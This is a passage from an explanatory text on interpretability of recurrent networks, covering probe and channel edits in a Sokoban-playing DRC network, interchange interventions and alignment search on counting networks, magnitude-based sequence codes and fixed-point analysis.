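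The network is a DRC(3,3), short for "deep repeated convolutional LSTM", which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has three LSTM layers and runs each three times per move, so nine layers of computation separate an observation from the next move. It learned to play through reinforcement learning, with rewards for putting boxes on targets and a small penalty for each step. It was not given a simulator of the game or a search procedure.

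Each layer's hidden state has 32 channels, 96 in all, and each channel is a grid with one number for every square of the board. A convolution computes a square's new values from the three-by-three patch around it, using the same weights (a kernel) everywhere on the board. A pooled signal carries a rough summary across the whole board, but detailed spatial information moves only one square per convolution. If the network builds a long route square by square, it needs many passes and must carry the unfinished route in its state from one move to the next.

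The network solves 76.6% of medium-difficulty levels, and 81.3% if researchers make it process the first observation for six extra steps before it moves. This improvement suggests that the network does useful computation during those steps, but does not show what it computes.

### Editing a plan through probes

Two groups used probes at about the same time to look for a plan in the hidden state. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes on their own DRC(3,3). For each square, the probes predicted the direction in which a box would next leave it and the direction from which the agent (the figure that the network moves) would next enter it, or "never" if that would not happen.

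To make the network represent a square as class $k$, they then added the probe's weight vector for that class, $w_k$, to the LSTM's memory cell at that square. Each test level had a short route and a long one, and the unedited network took the short one. The researchers marked squares on the short route as "never" and marked the start of the long route with the direction leading into it. They repeated these edits as the level went on, and counted a success if the network solved the level by the long route.

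| Layer edited | Agent's route: trained probe | Agent's route: random vector | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors were about as long as the trained ones, so they measure how often an edit of that size diverts the network regardless of its content. For the agent's route, success rates varied widely between random vectors, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points, so some meaningless edits evidently worked quite often. The clearest result is for the box's route in layer 3, where the random vectors almost never succeeded. The test set is less varied than its size suggests, because the 200 levels of each type are 25 designs, each rotated and reflected into eight versions.

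Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in the preprint *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested a different trained DRC(3,3) on hard levels from the standard collection. They report that they needed a more precise edit to see effects there. If $p$ is the probe's vector and $\alpha$ the score that the researcher wants the probe to give, the edited state is

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - h \cdot p).$$

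This is the smallest change that raises the score to $\alpha$. In the running-maximum pair, take $p = (1,1)$, $h = (3,2)$ and $\alpha = 9$. The score is 5, so the formula adds (2, 2) to $h$, giving (5, 4), which scores 9. Bush and colleagues' edit would add (1, 1) whatever the score was. For the direction probes, Taufeeque and colleagues also set the scores of the competing classes to zero.

Edits with the box probe changed the next move as intended in 49.3% of cases, and edits with the agent probe did so in 7.1%. The preprint also reports "best-case" scores of 82.5% and 20.7%, which later work uses for comparison. These scores count a case as a success if the edit works for any of the three alternative directions without causing an obvious deadlock. The preprint uses this rule because edits that would strand a box against a wall seemed less likely to work.

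But three attempts are more likely than one to include a success, even if deadlocks don't affect the results. Three independent attempts with a 49.3% chance each would produce at least one success 87% of the time, and three with a 7.1% chance would do so 20% of the time. The best-case scores are close to these figures, so they don't show that most of the failed edits would have led to deadlocks.

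The effects also tended not to last. When the researchers stopped enforcing a poor plan, the network usually computed a better one and followed it. They suspect this happened partly because they had edited only one square, and its neighbours still held information that contradicted the edit.

The two groups disagreed about whether the network performs search. Bush and colleagues saw the decoded plans grow forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at a time, and concluded that the network's algorithm strongly resembles parallelized bidirectional search. They describe this part of their evidence as qualitative. Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the plan with the highest value. They looked for a stored value for each plan, found none, and concluded in 2024, with low confidence, that the network does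 not search in this sense.

### Path channels

In the preprint *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied individual channels and weights rather than probes. They inspected all 96 channels of the 2024 network and classified 59 as path channels, which hold future movements. For example, a high value at a square in a "box-right" channel means that a box will move right from that square, though in some channels the sign is reversed. Twenty of the path channels hold box movements, 10 hold agent movements and 29 combine several directions. The other 37 channels consist of 8 that extract the next move, 8 that mark targets, boxes or the agent, and 21 that the researchers could not label.

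According to the explanation, recurrent kernels extend these paths. For example, in a corridor with a box on square 1 and a target on square 5, the box must move right from squares 1, 2, 3 and 4. The observation activates the box-right channel near both ends, say at squares 1 and 4. One kernel extends the path forward from 1 to 2 and another extends it backward from 4 to 3, which completes the path. Other kernels, with smaller weights, let a path turn a corner. Walls and targets contribute negative values that stop the extension.

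Short-term path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, while long-term ones cover moves about 10 to 50 steps ahead. This lets the network store two plans for one square. If one box will move right across a square and another will later move down across it, a long-term channel stores the downward move until the first box has passed.

If this account is right about where the network stores its plans and what they contain, erasing what the path channels have accumulated should do far more damage than erasing the memory of the other channels, and rewriting a path should change where the boxes go.

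### Clearing a channel's memory

Holding a path channel at zero would also stop it from passing on what the network has just computed from the board, so Taufeeque and colleagues removed only its memory. At each step, the procedure works like this:

1. The network arrives with a hidden state built up from all earlier observations.
2. The researchers set a second copy of the state to zero and run the network from there on the previous observation alone.
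3. They copy the resulting values of the chosen channels into the real hidden state and leave the other channels as they were.
4. The network reads the current observation and continues.

The cleared channels therefore contain only what the network can compute from a single observation. For the summing unit that reads 1, 1, 1, 1, repeating this replacement before every update gives a final value of 2, because the unit keeps the previous input and adds the current one. Clearing to zero before every update gives 1.

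The preprint reports the resulting drops in solve rate as percentages without making it obvious whether they are percentage points. The choice matters for how much ability the network had left:

| Channels whose memory was cleared | Reported drop | Levels still solved if the drop is relative | Levels still solved if it is in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% ± 2.8 | 32% | 19% |
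| The 37 other channels | 10.5% ± 1.9 | 69% | 66% |
| 37 randomly chosen path channels | 41.3% ± 2.4 | 45% | 35% |

The last two columns assume the 76.6% baseline for medium levels. The relative reading is almost certainly right. The preprint describes the figures as a percentage drop "compared to the original network", and elsewhere it reports a 100% drop for an ablation that left no levels solved, which would be impossible in percentage points from that baseline. However, it also uses a percentage sign for a change in percentage points, describing the gain from extra thinking time, from 76.6% to 81.3%, as 4.7%.

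On either reading, clearing 37 path channels did about four times as much damage as clearing the 37 others, so the number of channels can't explain the difference. The result also reflects how this network in particular works, because many medium levels can be solved without memory. A feedforward network trained in the same way solved 59.4% of them with no hidden state.

The 10.5% drop is evidence against a clean division between the path channels and the other 37. If those 37 held only short-term information, refreshing them from the previous observation should have had almost no effect. Either some of them hold memory that the network uses, or the refreshed values disrupted the network by conflicting with the older plan in the path channels. Their memory could also contribute more than 10.5%, since the intact path channels may have restored some of the lost information.

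Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the unlabelled channels contain heuristics for choosing moves. They say these channels are sometimes important on harder levels, but in their list of channels they describe them as not very useful. Clearing the 21 unlabelled channels separately from the other 16 would help settle how much they matter.

Some labelled channels are also only slightly more predictable than the unlabelled ones. To check their labels, the researchers used linear regression to predict each channel's activity from the board and from future movements. The average correlation was 66% for box-movement channels, 48% for the 29 channels that combine directions (almost half of the path channels), and 40% for the unlabelled channels. The researchers treat these figures as lower bounds, because a linear model can't capture plans that are still developing or that the network later rejects.

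In a harsher ablation, the researchers replaced the whole hidden state $h$ with its average at the start of every step, and the network solved no levels. Doing the same to the separate memory cell $c$ reduced the solve rate by only 21%. Most of the useful information in this LSTM therefore passes from step to step through $h$, so the researchers concentrate on $h$ in the rest of the analysis.

### Rewriting the next move

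The memory-clearing experiment shows that the path channels accumulate something the network needs, but a map of the level would have passed the same test. To check what the channels contain, Taufeeque and colleagues edited them according to their labels at 10,000 steps of play and recorded whether the agent changed its move as intended. As in 2024, they counted an edit as successful if any alternative move worked.

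| What the researchers edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Pooled next-action channels | 99.7% ± 0.2 |
| Grid next-action channels | 98.9% ± 0.4 |
| Box- and agent-movement channels | 88.1% ± 1.9 |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% ± 2.1 |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% ± 2.1 |
| Box movement, using the 2024 probe | 82.5% ± 2.5 |
| Agent movement, using the 2024 probe | 20.7% ± 0.7 |

The highest scores are the least informative about planning. A grid next-action channel extracts the coming move at the agent's square, and a pooled channel spreads that move across the board, where the network's output layers use it as input. Editing the pooled channels is therefore close to editing the output. These edits confirm that the researchers labelled the channels correctly, but a network with no plan could also have such channels.

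An edit to a box-movement channel affects the move less directly, because it must first change the agent-movement channels, then the grid next-action channels and then the pooled ones. These edits succeeded 86.3% of the time, which is good evidence that the network acts on the information in these channels. That rate is only slightly higher than the old probe's 82.5%, the error ranges overlap, and the experiments may have used levels of different difficulty. The more important gain is that the researchers could make these edits without training a probe, using the labels they had given to single channels.

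The agent-movement score of 53.2% looks low for channels that supposedly hold the agent's path. The researchers attribute this to including steps on which the agent was pushing a box, because they think these channels affect the next move only when it isn't. That would fit their finding that box plans are copied into the agent's path, but they did not report a score for only the steps without a push. Without that score, the agent-movement labels could still be partly wrong.

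All these scores concern a single move. The evidence that the channels represent moves far in the future is mainly predictive. Together, the channels predict movements up to 50 steps ahead with high accuracy. Bush and colleagues changed behaviour over whole levels by editing routes, which is closer to the evidence needed to support the explanation, although they used probes and hand-built levels.

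### Testing how the network chooses a route

The explanation also says how one path wins over another, and three further interventions by Taufeeque and colleagues tested this part.

In the first, they wrote two unfinished routes into the network's starting state. The left route was 13 squares long and the right one 7, but each lacked only its last two squares. The network chose the left route, whereas one that preferred short routes would have chosen the right. When the researchers left three squares missing on the left and two on the right, the network chose the right route. It apparently favours whichever route connects to the target first or, in a tie, the one that arrives with the stronger activation. On ordinary levels this is usually the shortest route, since paths grow one square at a time. The test is well designed because the two explanations predict opposite choices, but the researchers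 describe it for only one level.

The second intervention concerned backtracking. According to the explanation, when a growing path hits a wall, a negative value appears there and spreads back along the path, erasing it so that another path can replace it. When the researchers forced these values to be positive in one level, the network's plan ran straight through the wall.

The researchers repeated the intervention on steps from 512 levels where a path had faded sharply next to a negative value. Making the value positive preserved the path in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels but only 48.9% in short-term ones, so the proposed mechanism accounts for only about half of the short-term cases. They think the short-term figure is low because negative values in those channels also have other functions, such as suppressing competing directions.

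The third intervention removed connections instead of changing the hidden state. Channels for different directions inhibit each other at the same square through the kernels that connect them, so the strongest direction suppresses the rest. In a level with two equally good routes, one route normally faded within a couple of steps. When the researchers set the kernels between the box-down and box-right channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

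Because of these mechanisms, the 2025 preprint describes the network as having a transition model and something analogous to a value function, which goes well beyond the 2024 conclusion that it probably doesn't search. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a value. The strength of a path's activation determines which path survives, but it doesn't measure the quality of the outcome, as the 2024 definition seems to require. It doesn't depend on the length of the route, even though training penalized every step. The experiments support the claim that paths compete, but whether this competition counts as search depends on how search is defined.

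### Strengthening the kernels to reach further

If kernels build a path one square at a time, the explanation also suggests why the network fails on larger boards. It trained only on 10-by-10 grids, where no route had to extend very far. On a 40-by-40 version of one level, its path activations faded after 10 to 15 squares and never connected the box to the target. (The network's normal output layers accept only the original board size, so the researchers replaced them with a small probe that reads the next move from the final layer.)

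They then multiplied the weights of the kernels that carry hidden states into the LSTM by 1.2 in all three layers, without retraining. The paths reached further and the network solved the 40-by-40 level. On a family of zig-zag levels, the largest board it could solve grew from 15 by 15 to 25 by 25.

With a larger factor of 1.4, the plan on the 40-by-40 level got stuck in a loop and the activations on other squares changed chaotically. A simplified calculation shows why only a narrow range of factors works. Suppose each extension multiplies a path's activation by 0.8, so that 11% remains after ten squares. A factor of 1.2 raises the multiplier to 0.96, and 66% remains. A factor of 1.4 raises it to 1.12, and the activation more than triples. The real network limits its activations with tanh and sigmoid functions, so they can't grow indefinitely, but wrong paths could still become too strong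 for backtracking to erase.

The explanation led to a successful repair, but the most effective edit wasn't the one that follows most directly from the explanation. Scaling every kernel that carries the hidden state, including those that serve the 37 other channels, worked better than scaling only the kernels of the path channels or scaling all the network's weights. The experiment therefore supports the claim that fading activations cause the failure on large boards, but it also suggests that extending a path depends partly on connections outside the path channels.

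### Other training runs and unexplained behaviour

The results so far in the 2025 preprint concern one trained network, so the researchers examined four more, trained from different random seeds, to see whether the same structure appears in them. They labelled the channels automatically by how well each predicted future movements. On the original network, this method found all four pooled next-action channels and three of the four grid ones, and identified box and agent channels with an F1 score of 73.7% against the manual labels.

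Each of the four new networks had between 28 and 36 movement channels, some short-term and some long-term. All four had kernels that extend paths forward and backward, and most showed the expected pattern of inhibition between directions. Taufeeque and colleagues do not report clearing memory, editing moves or scaling kernels in these networks. Training seems to produce similar channels and weights reliably, but the evidence that the network depends on them comes from a single training run.

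Several behaviours of the original network also remain unexplained. It sometimes pushes one box part of the way, works on a second and then returns to the first, which saves steps, but the researchers can't say how or when it switches. Paths tend to grow towards boxes and targets instead of spreading in every direction, but only when the box and target are within about 10 to 15 squares of each other. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can make the network choose a different plan for no apparent benefit.

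## Replacing one stored value with another

Clearing the path channels showed that the Sokoban network needs what they accumulate, and rewriting them tested what they contain. Replacing a component's value is generally a stricter test of an explanation than erasing it, because the researcher has to predict which new output will appear. With erasure, the researcher usually predicts only that performance will fall, which is also what many rival explanations predict.

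Suppose a network sees between 1 and 20 items and must then produce the same number of responses, and the proposed explanation is that a certain subspace holds the count. If erasing that subspace ruins the responses, it may have held the count or the signal to start responding. If a researcher instead replaces the stored count with 5 after the network has seen three items, the explanation predicts exactly five responses, and any other number is evidence against it.

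Causal abstraction, the theory that treats an explanation as a simpler causal model of the network, explains this difference. Geiger and colleagues classify ablation as a test of a "three-variable collider", a model in which two variables both affect a third. In the counting example, the natural variables are an input, a switch that records whether the subspace is intact, and an output. Because the switch has the same setting for all twenty counts, a successful ablation supports a very coarse model with no variable for the count. Replacement tests a finer model, which distinguishes the twenty values and predicts a different output for each.

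### Copying a count from one run into another

In an interchange intervention, the researcher replaces a stored value in one run of a network (the target) with a value from another run of the same network (the source).

In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) used the method on a counting task. The network reads between 1 and 20 demonstration tokens (D) and then a trigger token (T). It must then produce one response token (R) for each D, followed by an end token. One explanation, which they call Up-Down, is a short program with two variables, Count and Phase. Count goes up by one at each D and down by one at each R, and Phase records whether the trigger has appeared. The program stops when Count reaches zero in the response phase.

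To test whether a subspace holds Count, a researcher could do the following:

1. Feed three D tokens to the target run and pause it. Count should be 3.
2. Feed five D tokens to the source run and save its hidden state. Count should be 5.
3. Copy the count subspace from the source state into the target state and leave everything else alone.
4. Feed the trigger to the target run and let it respond. It should now produce five R tokens and stop.

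This swap is a weak test on its own, because a second program also predicts five responses. The Up-Up program keeps two totals, a Demo Count of items seen and a Resp Count of responses given, and stops when they match. Before the trigger, Demo Count and Count are equal, so the researcher has to swap during the response phase to tell the programs apart. Suppose the target has read three D tokens, the trigger and one R, while the source has read five D tokens, the trigger and two Rs.

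| What the researcher copies | Result in the target | Responses still to come |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 seen, 1 given | 2 |
| Count | 3 left to give | 3 |
| Demo Count | 5 seen, 1 given | 4 |
| Resp Count | 3 seen, 2 given | 1 |

The four-step test has another gap. A recurrent network continues entirely from its state, so copying the whole state would also have produced five responses. The researcher can test whether the subspace carries more than Count by pausing the source before the trigger and the target after it. If the subspace carries only Count, a target that has started responding will give five more responses. If it also carries Phase, the target will go back to predicting demonstration tokens.

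Researchers can also write in a new value without a source run. *Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018), described above, was an early case that used a probe to edit an LSTM's states. The first Sokoban edits also relied on probes. Copying has the advantage that the network itself produced the new value. A probe-based edit changes the state along the direction that best changes the probe's answer, but the network may read the information along a different direction.

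### Learning which subspace to copy

The steps above assume that the researcher already knows where the count is. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds the subspace by training. The edited state is

$$h' = Q^{-1}\bigl((I - D)\,Q\,h^{\text{target}} + D\,Q\,h^{\text{source}}\bigr).$$

The matrix $Q$ rotates the hidden state into new coordinates. The diagonal matrix $D$ has a 1 for each coordinate that belongs to the variable and a 0 for each other coordinate. $I$ is the identity matrix. The formula takes the variable's coordinates from the source and the rest from the target, then rotates the result back.

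If the variable occupies a single direction $v$ of length 1, this reduces to

$$h' = h^{\text{target}} + \bigl((h^{\text{source}} - h^{\text{target}}) \cdot v\bigr)\,v.$$

If the running-maximum pair has a target state of (3, 2), a source state of (7, 0) and $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, the formula adds (1, 1) to the target and gives (4, 3). If the next input is 1, the pair outputs 7, the source's maximum, whereas overwriting unit A alone with 7 gave 9.

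To find $Q$, the researcher keeps the network's weights fixed and generates many pairs of runs. For each pair, the researcher sets the proposed program's variable to its value in the source run and records the program's output. The researcher then makes the matching swap in the network and adjusts $Q$ by gradient descent until the network's predictions agree with the program's. Grant and colleagues trained each $Q$ on 10,000 swaps. They tried swapping either 16 coordinates or half the state and kept whichever worked better. For LSTMs, they joined the hidden state and the memory cell into one vector before rotating it.

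Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the proportion of held-out swaps after which the network's output matches the program's prediction. Grant and colleagues counted a trial as a failure if it had even one wrong response token or a misplaced end token.

The baseline for an IIA score depends on which swaps the researcher samples. Grant and colleagues chose the moment of each swap evenly from demonstration and response tokens, so the source and target should be in the same phase about half the time. In those pairs, swapping Phase should change nothing, so an edit with no effect would pass the Phase test. An edit that copied the entire state would pass the Count test on the same pairs. The baseline for either variable is therefore roughly 50%, far above the success rate of guessing a number between 1 and 20.

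### Number variables in GRUs and LSTMs

Grant and colleagues trained GRUs and LSTMs with 128 units, five of each for every version of the task. The Multi-Object version has three kinds of demonstration token, and the Single-Object version has one. The Same-Object version uses one token for both demonstrations and responses, so a token alone doesn't determine whether the network should count up or down. All the networks they analysed were more than 99% accurate on their task, including on four quantities left out of training.

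| Network and task | Count | Phase | Demo Count | Resp Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, Multi-Object | 94.6% | 93.7% | 48.1% | 41.7% |
| GRU, Single-Object | 90.8% | 88.9% | 60.6% | 47.7% |
| GRU, Same-Object | 37.0% | 37.3% | 25.0% | 40.2% |
| LSTM, Multi-Object | 99.3% | 99.1% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| LSTM, Single-Object | 98.9% | 99.1% | 40.9% | 43.9% |
| LSTM, Same-Object | 95.8% | 95.0% | 86.0% | 80.1% |

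For the Multi-Object and Single-Object tasks, the Up-Down program clearly fits better. A network with only a single Count will pass the Demo Count test whenever neither run has reached the trigger, so scores around 50% for the Up-Up variables don't mean that the networks partly use them.

The network encodes the variables in subspaces rather than individual units. In a 20-unit LSTM, two units visibly tracked the count, but copying both units' values from one run into another gave an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of only 39.9%. The failures had no consistent pattern, such as always being off by one. A single learned direction reached 82.6% in the same network, although Grant and colleagues found it using a more flexible map than a rotation.

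Even the networks that fit well match the program only approximately. In the 128-unit Multi-Object GRU, swaps failed more often when the counts were large and when the source and target counts were far apart. The program would show no such pattern, since it can replace a 15 with a 5 as easily as a 6 with a 5. Grant and colleagues therefore call the variables "graded" or "symbol-like", and note that people show similar effects when they compare numbers.

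However, the test itself could be part of the cause. Every run that reaches 20 passes through the small numbers first, so both the network and the learned rotation were trained more on small counts. Grant and colleagues acknowledge both imbalances but did not separate their effects. Fitting a new rotation on equal numbers of swaps at each count would help, because if the pattern remained, it would be more likely to come from the network.

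The Same-Object GRUs are the main exception. They solve the task as well as the others, but their Phase score of 37.3% is lower than the score expected from an edit with no effect. Grant and colleagues plotted one such network's state along the two directions in which it varied most. During the demonstration, the state moved along a line. At the trigger, it jumped to the start of a parallel line, then moved in the same direction as before, at a speed that depended on the number of items.

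They wrote a third program, Increment-Up, to describe this. It works like a progress bar of length 20. After five items, each response advances the bar by 20/5 = 4, so it fills after five responses. After ten items, each response advances it by 2. With a rotation, swaps based on this program still reached only 58.1%.

Grant and colleagues then replaced the rotation with a more flexible linear map, $z = X(h + b)$, where $X$ is an invertible matrix and $b$ is a learned vector. $X$ is a symmetric matrix whose columns can be rescaled or flipped in sign during training, so the search covers only some invertible matrices. Unlike a rotation, this map can skew the state, so the variables need not lie along perpendicular directions.

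With this map, the scores of the Same-Object GRUs rose to 99.1% for Count and 99.2% for Phase. But they also rose to 97.4% for Demo Count and 98.1% for Resp Count, so the same networks now matched two different programs. Grant and colleagues suggest that this happens because Count is Demo Count minus Resp Count, and a linear map can build one from the others. They conclude that researchers can recover variables like Count and Phase from the state, change them and get predictable behaviour, but not that these GRUs have separate Count and Phase variables.

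The more flexible map fits some programs better than others. For Increment-Up, its accuracy was 89.4% in a Same-Object GRU and 72.2% in a Multi-Object GRU. High accuracy with such a map is therefore good evidence that a researcher can control the count, but weaker evidence about which program the network runs.

### The same task in transformers

Grant and colleagues also trained two-layer transformers, which can use all the earlier tokens and so don't have to carry a count forward. This makes copying the entire state an informative experiment, whereas in a recurrent network it would make the target run continue as the source run. They replaced the whole vector at the current token, after the first layer, with one from another run. In Multi-Object transformers with rotary position encodings, which encode where each token is, 96.4% of trials continued as if nothing had changed.

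Swaps of Count succeeded only 11–13% of the time in the transformers. These models better matched a program that assigns +1 to each demonstration token and −1 to each response token, then adds up the whole history again at every step. Swapping the value assigned to a single token succeeded 80.0% of the time in the Multi-Object transformers with rotary encodings. The success rate rose to 93.5% when training included filler tokens, which stopped a token's position from revealing the count. The transformers trained without filler tokens had probably relied partly on position.

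Grant and colleagues also explain the missing Count with a proof. If a transformer passes a running total from token to token, each update needs another attention layer, so a two-layer network can't keep a total for 20 items. The transformers and recurrent networks behave almost identically on this task, so the researchers needed interventions to show that the two use different methods.

### A code based on magnitude

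DAS failed on the Same-Object GRUs even though they counted correctly. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Potts and colleagues, 2024) describes another such failure and explains how the networks stored the information that DAS had missed.

The networks were GRUs trained to repeat a sequence of up to nine random tokens drawn from a set of 30 symbols. During repetition, the network received each of its outputs as the next input. Networks with 48 and 64 units repeated 95% and 97% of sequences perfectly, and larger ones repeated essentially all of them.

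A natural explanation is that the network stores the token at each position in its own subspace. To test this, Csordás and colleagues used a form of DAS that learns a rotation and assigns each rotated coordinate to at most one position. Suppose the network reads X d Y c in the target run and b 4 a 1 in the source run. If the explanation is correct, copying the subspaces for positions 1 and 3 from source to target should make the network repeat b d a c. They also tested a second explanation, in which each subspace holds a pair of neighbouring tokens.

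| Edit | 48 units | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap subspaces for single tokens | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Swap subspaces for pairs of tokens | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Edit built for a magnitude code | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

Both kinds of swap worked in the largest networks and failed almost completely in the smallest. Csordás and colleagues looked at the gates that control how much new content enters the state. In a 1,024-unit network, the gates of different units closed sharply at different positions, so each position had its own set of units. In a 64-unit network, all the gates closed gradually together, so later tokens entered the same units as earlier ones, but at a smaller scale.

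Csordás and colleagues call the result an onion representation, and they built a toy model to show how it works. Let the token a be the vector (1, 0) and b be (0, 1), and multiply the scale by 0.4 at each new position. The sequence a b a becomes

$$1\,(1,0) + 0.4\,(0,1) + 0.16\,(1,0) = (1.16,\ 0.4).$$

The larger number belongs to a, so the network outputs a. It then receives that a as input and subtracts it at scale 1, which leaves (0.16, 0.4). b's number is now larger, so the network outputs b and subtracts it at scale 0.4. This leaves (0.16, 0), so the last output is a. The method works for any factor below 0.5, because all the later tokens together then add less than the current one.

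No subspace in this model belongs to the second position. All three positions use the same two directions, so copying the first coordinate from another run brings over everything that run stored about a, at every position at once. To change the second token from b to a, a researcher has to subtract b and add a at the second position's scale:

$$(1.16,\ 0.4) + 0.4\,\bigl((1,0) - (0,1)\bigr) = (1.56,\ 0).$$

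The toy network then outputs a a a. For the trained GRUs, Csordás and colleagues learned a vector $E$ for each token and a scale for each position, with separate scale parameters for every unit. To replace an old token at position $j$ with a new one, they used

$$h' = h + s_j \odot (E_{\text{new}} - E_{\text{old}}), \qquad s_j = g\gamma^{\,j} + \beta j + c,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the vectors unit by unit and $g$, $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $c$ are learned vectors. This edit succeeded 87% of the time in 64-unit networks. When the researchers fixed $\gamma$ and $\beta$ at 1, which removed the exponential change in scale, it succeeded only 21% of the time. The way the scale changes with position is therefore essential to the edit.

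Csordás and colleagues tested whether DAS can find small subspaces in small networks by training GRUs that did not receive their own outputs during repetition, since the magnitude code depends on that feedback. In 64-unit versions of these networks, swapping pairs succeeded 95% of the time, so DAS can work at that size. The test is less useful at 48 units, where swapping pairs succeeded only 18% of the time and the networks repeated just 88% of sequences correctly.

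The magnitude edit also worked 94–95% of the time in the two largest networks, where the subspace swaps worked as well, so its success alone doesn't identify the code. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the larger networks also close their gates in order from one position to the next, and that the edit can imitate this because it has a separate scale for each unit. In the small networks, the evidence for a magnitude code is the combination of failed swaps, successful edits, and gates that closed in the way the code requires.

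The 64-unit network repeats 97% of random sequences, so it must store which token was at each position. The failed swaps refuted the assumption that each position has its own linear subspace, but they did not show that this information was missing. When DAS fails, the safest conclusion is that the search found no suitable subspace of the kind and size it allowed.

### How flexible the map may be

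If a failed swap might only mean that the map was too simple, it is tempting to keep trying more flexible maps until one succeeds. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this eventually makes the test meaningless. If the map from hidden states to a program's variables can be any invertible function, then any network can match any program perfectly, under five assumptions:

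- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- No two inputs produce the same hidden state in any layer.
- In every layer, some hidden state produces each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to give every variable in the program a place.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the proof works because the map can act as a lookup table. Each input has its own hidden state, so the map can identify the input from the state and label the state with the values the program would have at that point. A swap then combines labels from two inputs. Usually no real input has that combination of labels, so the map can translate it back into any hidden state, and some hidden state always makes the network give the program's answer.

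The second assumption can fail in recurrent networks that discard information. The running-maximum pair reaches the state (5, 0) after reading either 3, 5, 1 or 4, 5, 2, so no map could distinguish those inputs. This gives limited protection because most trained networks don't erase differences so completely, and a very flexible map could use even tiny traces of earlier inputs.

Sutter and colleagues also show that training can find such maps in practice. Their experiments used feedforward networks and transformers, but no recurrent networks. Their flexible map was a reversible neural network, which can compute complicated functions but always has an inverse. In one task, a small feedforward network received two pairs of vectors and had to decide whether the vectors matched in both pairs or in neither. The most flexible map achieved an IIA above 80% even when the feedforward network was untrained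 and had random weights.

The second task was to complete sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. The proposed program stores the order of the names in a variable. Flexible maps matched this program perfectly to untrained transformers of every size tested. The largest transformer, with 410 million parameters, began to show the ability to do the task only around training step 3,000, yet a sufficiently flexible map gave nearly perfect scores throughout training. An untrained network still passes on information about its input, so a flexible enough map can use that information to do the task itself.

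The theorem proves that a suitable map exists, but not that it can be learned from limited data or will work on new inputs. In the sentence task, Sutter and colleagues found that maps trained with one set of names failed on different names, which suggests that the maps had learned something about particular names rather than a general variable for their order. The maps did work on new sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary held-out test set would not have exposed the problem.

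The usual reply is to restrict the map. Sutter and colleagues recommend a linear one if there is good reason to think the network stores the relevant features linearly. Otherwise, they say, the researcher has to balance the map's accuracy against its complexity, and they know of no principled way to do that. Linear maps may also have learned part of the sentence task, since they sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy.

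Geiger and colleagues argue instead that the theory should permit non-linear maps, because requiring linear ones could hide real structure. They also argue that the usefulness of a particular decomposition is a hypothesis that experiments can refute. The two positions are compatible if the researcher chooses a limited family of maps before running the test. Without some limit, the hypothesis can't fail, because there is always a map that passes every test.

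An edit can be constrained without being linear. The edit that Csordás and colleagues designed is non-linear as a map from states to tokens, but it follows from a specific mechanism they had seen in the gates. It also isn't unusually flexible. In a 64-unit GRU, its token vectors and scale parameters contain about 2,200 adjustable numbers, compared with roughly 2,700 for the rotation and assignment of coordinates to positions that failed there. The edit also failed more often in the 64-unit networks that received no feedback, where the magnitude code wouldn't work. It succeeded 41% of the time in those networks, compared with 87% in those with feedback.

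The results with untrained networks and unfamiliar names suggest two checks for recurrent networks. One is to repeat the whole search on a network with random weights, where high accuracy would mean that the map, rather than anything the network learned, produces the result. The other is to withhold some values of the variable while fitting the map. In the counting task, a researcher could fit the rotation without any swap that involves 5, then copy a 5 into a run that has processed three items. A map that had only memorized the counts it was trained on would probably fail. Even if the map is linear and passes both checks, a swap can still succeed through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use.

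## Pushing the state to test explanations based on attractors

Copying a count from one run into another tests what the state holds at one moment, but some explanations are about how the state changes over time. For example, if a network adds up evidence along a line of fixed points, its state should stay where the evidence has put it and return to the line if pushed off. Researchers can test an explanation like this by pushing the state slightly, letting the network keep running, and measuring how much of the push remains.

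The size of the expected remainder comes from the intact network. The researcher finds its fixed points, then calculates the Jacobian at each one.

### Finding the fixed points

Running a network reveals the stable fixed points that it settles into, but it moves away from the unstable ones. The usual search can find both because it adjusts the state directly instead of following the network's own motion. If $F$ is the network's update and $N$ is the number of units, the search computes

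$$q(h) = \frac{1}{N}\,\lVert h - F(h, 0)\rVert^2,$$

which is the average squared change per unit in one step without input. It then changes $h$ by gradient descent, with the weights held fixed, until $q$ is close to zero.

The one-unit network $h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1})$ moves from 0.1 up to its attractor near 0.96. A search started at 0.1 instead moves down to the unstable fixed point at 0, because $q$ decreases in that direction. A search started at 0.5 moves up to the attractor.

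A search like this can also end at fixed points that the network never goes near. To avoid that, Maheswaranathan and colleagues started their search from states that their sentiment networks had reached on real reviews. They accepted any state with $q$ below $10^{-8}$ and found about 500 for each type of network. These may be slow points rather than fixed points, since the threshold allows a typical unit to change by up to 0.0001 per step. Even a unit that kept drifting in one direction at that rate would move less than 0.02 over an average review of 175 words.

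### What becomes of a push

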